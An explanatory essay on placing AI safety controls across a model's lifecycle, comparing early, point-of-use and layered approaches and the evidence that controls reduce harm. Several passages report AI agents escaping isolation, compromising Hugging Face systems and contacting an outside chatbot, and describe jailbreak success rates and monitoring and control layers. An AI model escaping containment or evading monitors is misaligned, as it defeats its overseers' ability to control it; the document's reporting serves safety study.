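# Where to Place Safety Controls in the Lifecycle of Generative AI, and How Well They Work

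## The lifecycle of a generative model and its safety controls

A generative AI model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of examples and can produce new text, images, sound or computer code of the same kind. The most familiar are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A safety control is any technical or organisational measure meant to reduce harm from such a model. Examples include filtering dangerous documents out of the training data, testing a model before launch, and asking customers to prove who they are. Controls can be applied at any stage of the model's lifecycle, which runs from gathering data through training, testing, release, adaptation and use to retirement. Different firms often handle different stages. Specialists disagree about which stage safety efforts should rely on most, and they have little evidence about which controls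 reduce real-world harm.

Suppose three firms handle a language model in turn. The first is the developer, the organisation that trains the original general-purpose model. The second makes teaching software and trains the model further on worked school exercises. It is an adapter, which is anyone who changes a released model (EU guidance says "downstream modifier"). The third is the deployer, the organisation that offers a model to users within a product or service, in this case a homework app for pupils aged eleven to sixteen. A fourteen-year-old with a chemistry assignment asks the app which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and then asks how someone would make the resulting gas on purpose. The app should give a straight answer to the first question but probably not to the second, and all three firms have had some chance to decide what the pupil sees.

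### From raw data to a tested model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages of development, from data collection to updates after launch. It adds that the stages overlap and that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. A slightly finer division suits safety controls better, because testing and internal use each have their own controls.

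Developers and data workers first collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The main control at this stage is filtering, which removes abusive material or dangerous knowledge and so limits what the model can learn. A filter could remove detailed accounts of chemical weapons, but removing the warning on a bleach bottle would be impractical and undesirable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a paper on how a developer might argue that its protections are good enough, treats the effectiveness of data filtering as an open question because dangerous knowledge often has good uses too.

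In pretraining, the developer runs the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad information but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the main control at this stage is security. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, covers the integrity of the training data, which an attacker might tamper with, and the confidentiality of the weights.

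Post-training comes next. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model behave harmlessly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training process rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the kind they do not. This changes how the model tends to respond, so it would explain which cleaning products to keep apart but decline to give a recipe for a dangerous mixture. The knowledge behind the recipe may still be in the weights. Developers can also try "unlearning", which aims to erase particular knowledge after training and costs much less than retraining on cleaner data. However, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* notes that researchers have found ways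 round the current methods.

Testing follows training or, more often, alternates with it. One common form is red teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce harmful output. Test results help the developer decide whether to release the model, on what terms, and with which further protections, but testing does not itself change the model. Some developers now want safety checks before training has finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

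A developer's own staff use a model before the public does. For this stage, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company account from November 2026, lists alignment tests (checks on whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and close monitoring. For the earlier research phase, it lists a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The controls at both stages act on what the model can reach. They are needed because a model can cause harm without any customer using it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

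### Release and what follows it

Release is the point at which outsiders get access. A developer may deploy a finished system, such as ChatGPT, which combines GPT models with an interface, filters and other software. Or the developer may release the model itself for others to build on. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), a briefing paper produced with IBM Consulting, divides the wide range of possible arrangements into five types.

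| Release type | What the developer can still do | Main difficulty for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Control all use of the model and protect the data in it | Outsiders can hardly audit it |
| Hosted: people use it through the developer's own interface | Block answers to sensitive questions and track use | Outsiders have little insight into how the model works |
| API: other firms' software connects to it, usually for a fee | Keep control of the model while customers adapt it | Attackers can infer some of the model's details |
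| Downloadable | Publish documentation, with little ability to track use | Misuse is easier, and users may bypass safeguards |
| Fully open | Draw on outsiders to audit and improve the model | Misuse is likelier, and accountability is unclear |

API stands for application programming interface. The last two rows cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The line above those rows is the most important in the table for safety controls, because the developer's or a contractor's computers handle every question in the rows above it but need not do so for open-weight models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that users of open-weight models can often undo post-training protections cheaply and remove the filters altogether.

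Open weights also allow for another actor, the model host, which runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. OpenAI calls these firms inference providers. A host can log traffic and refuse customers even if it did not train the model or design any product with it.

In the homework case, adaptation comes next. The teaching-software firm fine-tunes the model on its exercises, though it could have chosen a lighter method, such as writing better instructions or connecting the model to a library of textbooks. The main control at this stage is a new evaluation against the intended use, since the developer's test results describe the model before it was adapted. The World Economic Forum adds drift monitoring, which compares the adapted model's performance over time with what the adapter expected.

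The app firm then builds the product. Its main control is a filter, usually a smaller model called a classifier, which sorts questions and answers into acceptable and unacceptable and acts on that text. Once the app is in use, the firm may also restrict who can use some features, for example by requiring proof of age or profession. It can also monitor past conversations for patterns. One pupil's question about gas means little, but forty such questions from one account in a night might lead the firm to close the account. Watermarking, which hides a pattern in the model's output that software can detect later, also belongs at this stage because it helps trace material that has already left the app.

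Retiring a model gets little attention, although NIST includes decommissioning among the stages at which risks can arise. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

### Controls, gates and guardrails

A gate is a control that can stop something from passing to the next stage. It may stop one document at the data filter, one answer at the app's output filter, or a whole model at the release decision. Many controls are not gates. Drift monitoring gives a warning, a watermark labels an image but lets it through, and documentation describes a model's known limits to the adapter, who may ignore them.

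A test result does not stop a model's release unless someone has the authority to hold the model back and is willing to use it. When Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model, the company still decides whether to release it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the Institute tests models for the government but is not a regulator. It depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee early access to a model, or any action when the Institute and the company disagree about its safety.

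Gates can also fail by letting harmful requests through or by blocking harmless ones. A filter that blocks every mention of toxic gas would stop the pupil's second question, but also the first, which was a reasonable question about staying safe in a kitchen. Measuring how well a filter works therefore requires counting the harmless requests it blocks as well as the harmful ones.

"Guardrail" is a less precise term. The World Economic Forum applies it to nearly everything, including guidelines, principles and practices. It divides guardrails into technical ones, which rely on tools and automated systems, and procedural ones, which rely on people following a process. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for a control that acts while the model is in use, such as a filter on requests or answers. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates changes a firm makes to a model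 from controls it places around the model.

### What each firm can change

The developer controls more of the lifecycle than the other two firms. It chooses the data, runs the pretraining, does the first safety training and sets the terms of release. The other two cannot realistically redo that work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could reuse the methods of AI safety, likewise treats retraining on altered data as feasible only for well-resourced actors with complete training infrastructure.

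Yet the developer does not design the homework app, write its instructions, check the pupils' ages or decide what happens when a child seems distressed. How much it can do after release depends on which release method in the table it chose. If it sells access through an API, it can filter traffic, replace the model with a safer version and cut off a customer. A developer that has published the weights can publish better ones, but it cannot make other firms switch to them.

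The teaching-software firm can change the model's weights and therefore its behavior, including behavior that the developer trained into it deliberately. This is far cheaper than building a model. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly fine-tuned one of its models for about $10,000. The teaching-software firm chooses the training exercises, can add examples of how to answer a child who asks about poisons, and can test the resulting model before passing it on. It cannot change the data used in pretraining, and if it works through an API, it can fine-tune only as far as the developer's service allows.

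The app firm works outside the model. It writes the standing instructions, supplies the textbook pages, chooses the filters, decides who may open an account and can take the app offline immediately if necessary. *Position* rates these controls as easy to modify, requiring low to moderate expertise and at most moderate computing power. A firm can remove them as easily as it adds them. The firm cannot alter the model's own response when an oddly worded question gets past the filter, unless it starts fine-tuning the model and becomes an adapter itself.

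The pupil controls only the wording of the prompt, but that is sometimes enough to get around the safety controls. NIST warns that models with restrictions on their output may still produce harmful recommendations in response to novel or less explicit prompts.

One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also offers them to the public in ChatGPT. In such a company, the people who see a failure in the product can, at least in principle, talk directly to the people who trained the model. The three companies in the homework case rely on contracts and documentation to communicate instead.

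### The problem as the Presidio framework put it

The AI Governance Alliance, a group convened by the Forum, released the Presidio framework in January 2024. The group's contributors included academics and staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM. Two of the obstacles to safe generative AI that the framework names closely fit the homework case. One is fragmentation. According to the Forum, a view of the whole lifecycle, from first design to continued adaptation and use, "is currently missing", so people form partial pictures of how a model came about and what risks it carries. The other is "guardrail ambiguity". People agree that controls are important, but it is unclear how well each one works, what its limits are, at which stage it belongs and who is accountable for it.

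If the pupil does get the recipe, the developer can point to its safety training, the teaching-software firm to the developer's test results, and the app firm to both. Each may have acted sensibly given the information it had.

The framework is a diagnosis by practitioners and offers no measurements. It discusses only a couple of sample controls for each phase, and its remedy, to "shift left" by placing controls as early as possible, is one position among several. Later sources support much of the diagnosis. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes gaps in the evidence on effectiveness partly to the speed of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work. On accountability, NIST lists "value chain and component integration" as a separate risk, in which firms build on third-party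 datasets, models and software that they may not have vetted and sometimes cannot trace. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the absence of safety evidence before release, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and inadequate liability and redress.

In August 2026, GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues. It groups current safeguards into five practices at three levels. Pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques, such as safety training, work at the level of the model, while monitoring and access control work at the level of deployment. The fifth practice, evaluation before deployment, is placed at the level of governance because its results inform the decision to release,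 the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. The paper describes how frontier developers apply each practice, what its limits are and what empirical evidence exists, which is much of what the Forum had found missing.

Their scope is narrower than the Forum's, however. The map covers extreme misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it excludes a homework app that gives a child bad advice. It also covers only what frontier developers do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that classifiers and end-user monitoring may also be relevant to downstream developers who configure their own deployments. In the homework example, that would be the app firm. None of the five practices is specific to the teaching-software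 firm, even though it can change the model's behavior for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

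## Three views on where safety controls belong

If the three firms behind the homework app had money for one more safety control between them, specialists would disagree about where to spend it. Some would give the money to the developer, because any fix to the model also reaches the other two firms and every other customer. Others would give it to the app firm, because only that firm knows that the person asking about toxic gas is a pupil with a chemistry assignment. A third group would spread the money along the whole chain. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, but each leads to a different budget and different demands on the law.

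### As early as possible

The phrase "shift left" comes from software testing. On a project plan that runs from left to right, testing traditionally sits near the right end, and moving it left means looking for faults while the code is still easy to change. The World Economic Forum, which applies the idea to generative models in its Presidio framework, cites a 2001 article by Larry Smith for the term.

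The argument starts with cost, and the Forum uses personal data as its example. Some countries let people demand that a company delete the data it holds about them. If a developer has trained a model on someone's home address, it may have to retrain the model to comply, and a company that adapts the model will struggle to keep the address from appearing in answers. Leaving the address out of the training data would have prevented both problems.

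Later actors also inherit early fixes. One developer's model can be used in hundreds of products, and if it handles questions about poisons sensibly, all of them benefit, including those whose makers never thought about poisons. People who use a model directly through the developer's own interface depend on early controls even more, since no adapter adds protections for them. A tester who finds a dangerous behavior during fine-tuning can report it while the developer can still change the training.

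Presidio breaks the idea into three shifts, each of which brings work forward by a stage:

- Release to building: the developer adds protections, and records facts about the model, while making it instead of at launch.
- Use to release: at launch, the developer adds further protections, sets norms for use and writes full documentation, so that adapters and users need not discover the weak points for themselves.
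- Application to adaptation: the adapter builds in protections for the intended use and documents them. In the homework case, the teaching-software firm would prepare the model for eleven-year-olds and tell the app firm what it had done.

The framework is milder than its slogan suggests. The Forum advises firms to weigh a control's effectiveness at a given stage against its cost and how much it reduces the model's creativity, and warns that placement may involve trade-offs with privacy, fairness, accuracy and transparency. At one point it makes the uncontroversial recommendation to put guardrails "where most effective".

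Child protection is the clearest case for the early view. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, has urged AI companies to adopt "safety by design", which includes keeping abuse material out of training data. A sexual image of a child is harmful no matter who asks for it or why, so a developer gives up nothing of value by making its model unable to produce one. Leaving controls until later is also risky, because closing accounts doesn't stop people who have downloaded a model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material.

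*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is safe enough. Many AI safety cases rest on the finding that a model did nothing bad in tests around deployment. The paper argues that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Aircraft engineers, for example, test what a bird strike does to a propeller, but as one step in a much longer argument about the decisions they made from the start.

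However, a control planned early may not act until much later. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) proposes a design in which a separate supervisory model checks the main one, and further software verifies outputs and monitors behaviour. Most of these controls operate while the system is running. Similarly, the app firm could design its output filter on the first day of the project, but the filter would not act until a pupil logged in.

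The analogy with software can also be challenged, because late repairs to an AI system may be cheaper. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance on mechanisms outside the model that monitor and constrain it without expensive retraining. If pupils find a way past the homework app's filter, for example, the app firm can change the filter and leave the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reports that developers rely more on controls after deployment than on removing knowledge from the model, because they can implement and assess the later controls more reliably. Later actors also inherit early mistakes. The Forum gives the example of data on pathogens, which helps a model assist with vaccine research but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. If a developer removes too much of this data, every school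 that buys a biology tutor built on the model gets a worse tutor.

Supporters of early controls can answer that an easy late fix works only while someone keeps running it. The filter hides the home address only while it is on, and anyone who has the weights can switch it off. This is a good reply for open-weight models and for knowledge with few legitimate uses, but it is weaker for a model that never leaves the developer's servers.

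Introducing safety measures at the start of pretraining is not always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that previous work had done so without examining whether the timing mattered. Measures introduced late might be superficial enough for later fine-tuning to remove, but introducing them too early might interfere with a model that has yet to learn basic language. The researchers varied the starting point and measured how often attacks on the resulting base models succeeded. Starting in the middle of training gave the safest models when they generated answers in the standard way, but starting at the beginning helped when they used an alternative method called SafeBeam.

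### At the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as an ordinary work email would. The harmful content is on the page behind the link, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

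The argument is that whether a request is harmful often depends on who is making it and what they will do with the answer, and the model's only information about either is what the user chooses to type. So a model that has to decide alone will refuse some harmless requests and grant some harmful ones, however well its developer has trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They think jailbreaks may be fixable, but a fraudster can ask for a persuasive email without using one.

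They find the same pattern in propaganda, where someone who wants to mislead the public can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Another of their examples is a student cheating on homework. A general chatbot lacks the context to identify an essay as an assignment. A homework app has that context, including the student's age and subject and perhaps the teacher's instructions, so they would put the control in the app.

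*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking who the user is. Safety training and filters already consider context, but they infer it from the request, so a user can mislead them by inventing a laboratory job or by splitting a harmful project into questions that each look like coursework. Under Wybitul's proposal, a classifier would sort each answer into a risk category, and the system would release the answer only if the user held the credentials for that category.

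In the initial version, everyday questions and general programming would need no credentials. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Unverified users whose requests clearly fell within one of those fields would get a refusal naming the credentials they needed. In borderline cases the model would still answer, but the system would keep fuller logs for later review. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone, verified or not.

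Wybitul concedes that the scheme reduces privacy somewhat, gives people unequal access and will sometimes block a harmless request. A capable amateur with no institutional backing would be at a disadvantage. Wybitul proposes detecting risky answers with small expert modules built into the model. A module would switch on when the model draws on a field such as virology, and would trigger the credential check. The design depends on earlier stages more than its title suggests, because the developer would have to choose the risk categories before the initial training. The modules are theoretical, and nobody has shown that they work in a large language model with the proposed structure.

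Some defences work outside the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor want most protection against misuse to be placed where an attacker uses the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have been improving for a couple of decades and can catch a message whether a person or a model wrote it. For the pupil's second question, it might mean a lock on the school's chemical store. Similarly, in October 2026 OpenAI asked governments to help modernise cyber defences and deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. Such defences cost the public money. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to pay part of that cost, since they profit from the good uses, but see no legal way to make them pay.

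Later events have weakened two of the essay's examples. In 2024 it said that information on making pathogens was readily available online and the hard part was the laboratory work, and that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Bengio and colleagues record that by November 2025 three leading developers had strengthened their protections because their own tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create a biological weapon. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The essay's reasoning about context still holds, since a question about viral proteins looks the same whoever sends it. But answering the wrong person is now riskier, which strengthens the case for accepting some unnecessary refusals.

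*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) is the most direct published reply. Cullen agrees with many of the essay's points but objects to blanket statements. Some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and it takes skill to tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions for child abuse imagery and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check consent and can only refuse all such images. They now write that many developers accept this because they can tolerate a model that refuses every nude, but not one that refuses every email. Given that concession, where to put a control depends largely on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and Cullen would probably agree.

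This view has more difficulty with a model that does damage nobody asked for. In the Hugging Face incident, the users were OpenAI's evaluators, who would have passed any credential check, and OpenAI reports that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Knowing who was asking, and why, would not have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and expected their argument to apply less strongly elsewhere.

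Their side can still answer that accidents also depend on surroundings, because the same model would not have harmed any outside company without a route to the internet. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument, calling safety "an emergent property of the deployment stack", meaning the model together with everything around it. Testing the model alone would miss most of the paper's concerns, which include whether permissions hold up under attack, whether a system with a long memory stays safe over many conversations, and whether an institution can still audit and overrule the system it has bought.

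### At every stage

People who want controls at every stage doubt that any of them is reliable alone. They favour defence in depth, which means using several controls so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Bengio and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. Their slices are training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and, outermost, society's ability to resist or recover from harm. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition, says that the outermost layer includes stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats.

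Several findings support the premise that every control has holes. People who rate a model's answers during training are inconsistent, and fairly simple manipulation can remove or forge a watermark. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. In a public contest, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks of this kind. Developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025 show the success rate falling slightly over time, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* again found that attackers succeed at a high rate.

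It is harder to show that the layers have different weaknesses. If the same oddly worded question gets past both the safety training and the filter, the two layers give little more protection than one. The 2026 report acknowledges that developers' safeguards vary in how effective they are and in how well they have been proven in the real world.

Developers can practise defence in depth without applying every control to every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes five families of control: limiting a model's knowledge, training its behaviour, detecting and blocking bad use, restricting access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. A developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds controls and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model with safer behaviour might need fewer access restrictions, and an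 open-weight release needs a different mix of controls from a model behind an API.

OpenAI published a detailed corporate version, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists its four layers: alignment; isolation, which limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach; safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions; and monitoring, with people ready to step in. OpenAI changes its emphasis on each layer as the model moves towards public release.

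| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations at large | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

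A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some models that were not yet up to its standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them.

The reasoning for the research stage is almost the reverse of shift left. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, especially in a model that has not finished its safety training, so it relies on containment. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind three barriers, and uses teams of its own strongest models to search for ways out. Monitors check everything the research models produce. A central system called the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the Control Room fails.

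Once employees start using a model for real work, it needs access to the company's code and messages, so most of those barriers have to be removed. OpenAI therefore first tests whether the model is aligned and whether monitors would notice if it misbehaved. A model is easier to catch if it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. After public release, the company also investigates suspects across multiple accounts and limits some of its models' strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities to users it has vetted. This restriction is similar to what Wybitul proposed.

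In one episode, monitoring caught a failure of isolation, which is how the policy intends the layers to work. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. The 35 seconds is measured from when somebody gives the order, so it excludes the time taken to reach that decision.

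In the July incident, by contrast, a single internal software service let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for one another and gave them a route to the internet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several controls at once. On the day OpenAI published its account of the incident, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

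Critics can also object that advice to use every layer doesn't help a firm with a limited budget. Each layer adds expense and blocks some harmless requests, and a firm that knows there are three other layers may take less care over its own. OpenAI can run all four because it owns the whole chain. The three firms behind the homework app can't do the same, since the app firm has no say over training and the developer may never learn what the pupils typed.

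Defenders of layered controls have a partial answer. OpenAI's account sets priorities for each stage, and the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to test controls both separately and together, which would reveal any layer that adds nothing. Neither measure helps much when the layers belong to different companies.

### Common ground and open questions

The three camps have much in common. Narayanan, who argued that safety is not a model property, is also listed as a senior adviser on *Second Key Update*, which describes four layers of controls. He and Kapoor say that aligning models and testing them for weaknesses are not useless. The World Economic Forum says that safe systems often need both technical tools and human procedures. All three camps accept that a model should refuse to make child abuse imagery, that stricter controls make a model less useful to honest people, and that a developer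 loses much of its control over a model once it publishes the weights. They also acknowledge a shortage of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, preferred monitoring accounts to training models, because an analyst can study hundreds of queries at once, but said in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked.

The remaining dispute is largely about facts, beginning with what would count as success. If a control blocks a thousand dangerous requests, it may have prevented a thousand harms, or the people making those requests may have switched to another model.

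The early view holds only if filtering the training data can keep dangerous abilities out of a model without removing too many useful ones. The safeguards a developer trains in must also survive fine-tuning and open release, or firms later in the lifecycle will inherit very little protection. Tests before release support both the early and every-stage views, but only if they sometimes stop a launch.

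The case for controls at the point of use depends largely on whether filters and access limits stop people who are trying to get past them, and whether monitoring catches misuse soon enough to matter. The case for defence in depth depends entirely on whether several controls together protect more than the best one alone.

Two further questions concern the firms more than the technology. The first is who can see each part of the lifecycle, since a control belongs with someone who can see the problem. The second is who is held responsible if a user gets harmful instructions despite the controls, which may determine where firms put those controls.

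## What would show that a control reduces harm

Suppose the app firm adds a filter for questions about poisons, and a month later announces that the filter has blocked a thousand of them. That number is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Many of the questions may have come from pupils doing chemistry homework. Others may have come from people who then reworded the question and got an answer, or who switched to a different chatbot. The firm could offer several kinds of evidence that the filter works, listed here from weakest to strongest.

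| Kind of evidence | What the app firm could report | How the next claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The app has a filter | The filter may miss most harmful questions |
| It scores well on a fixed test | It blocks 95 of the 100 harmful questions on a standard list | People who want an answer will try wordings that are not on the list |
| It holds against people trying to defeat it | Hired testers rarely get a forbidden answer | The forbidden answers may be useless, or easy to find with a search engine |
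| It lowers uplift | Volunteers do worse at a harmful task with the filter on than with it off | Real users may never have attempted the task, or may be more skilled than the volunteers |
| Incidents fall | Fewer pupils come to harm after using the app | Pupils may be taking the same questions to another app |
| Total harm falls after displacement | Fewer pupils come to harm, whichever app they use | There is no stronger claim, though something else may have caused the fall |

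This order suits deliberate misuse better than accidents. A filter that a determined adult could get around might still protect a fourteen-year-old who isn't trying to bypass it, so a good score on ordinary questions may be enough for accidents.

The existence of a control is weak evidence that it reduces harm. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several leading models. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both useful and harmful uses.

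### Test scores and attackers

Two rates summarize most of what we can learn from testing a filter. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get forbidden output that succeed within a stated number of tries.

The success rate depends heavily on the number of tries allowed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a success rate of about 50% within ten tries, which is equivalent to just under 7% per try if every try has the same independent chance of success. A developer could therefore accurately quote either 7% or 50% for the same model.

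A misuse detector can also score well on a fixed list without recognising harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) scored detectors separately on ordinary detection, detection under attack and false positives. Specialised products often reacted to superficial patterns in a request instead of its harmfulness, and many failed completely once the testers changed the form of the text. Asking a general model such as GPT-4 whether a request was harmful gave better overall results than any specialised product in the test.

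### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
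|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alarms are real. The filter flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, but there are so many of those that the false alarms far outnumber the 95 malicious requests it catches.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what the firm does with an alarm. If the filter blocks the request, one harmless request in a thousand is refused, and most of those users can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. That inconvenience is clearly worth accepting to stop 95 attempts to make a nerve agent, but it may not be worth accepting to stop 95 requests for rude poems. If the firm closes an account or calls the police after a single alarm, it will be wrong more than 99 times out of 100.

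Human review is expensive at these rates. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, the firm needs about 63 people working eight-hour days to find 95 malicious requests. Reviewers will see roughly 105 harmless cases for every real one, so they may be tempted to dismiss alarms without reading them properly. Catching all 100 malicious requests would hardly help, since it would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about 1 alarm in 12 would then be real.

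When tested, commercial filters can perform worse than in the example. *SITO* (2026) tested a text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts chosen to be difficult. If 1% of messages were harmful, a thousand times the share in the example, only 18% to 36% of flags for bullying, social engineering and money-mule recruitment would be correct.

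In three other categories the service flagged no harmless text, but each had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct. By similar arithmetic, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes more than 3,600 harmless cases with no false positives. The vendor's documentation gives no false positive rate for any of the six categories, and *SITO* concludes that only a platform's own traffic could show how many of its flags are correct.

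### Trials of uplift

A filter that resists attack reduces harm only if the answers it blocks would have helped someone cause harm. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word suggests an improvement that trials do not always find.

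How dangerous a model's output looks can differ from how much uplift it gives, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found at Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. One group had an unreleased model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. The 67 experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved the model.

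Between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions reached expert level, depending on the field, which was enough to pass the study's threshold in all four fields. The study counted uplift as material only if the plans improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, and only the radiological plans did. In the other three fields, a developer who looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would have overestimated how much they helped.

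Planning is also easier than laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for the research organisation Active Site, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and 77 also had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

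Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

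The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

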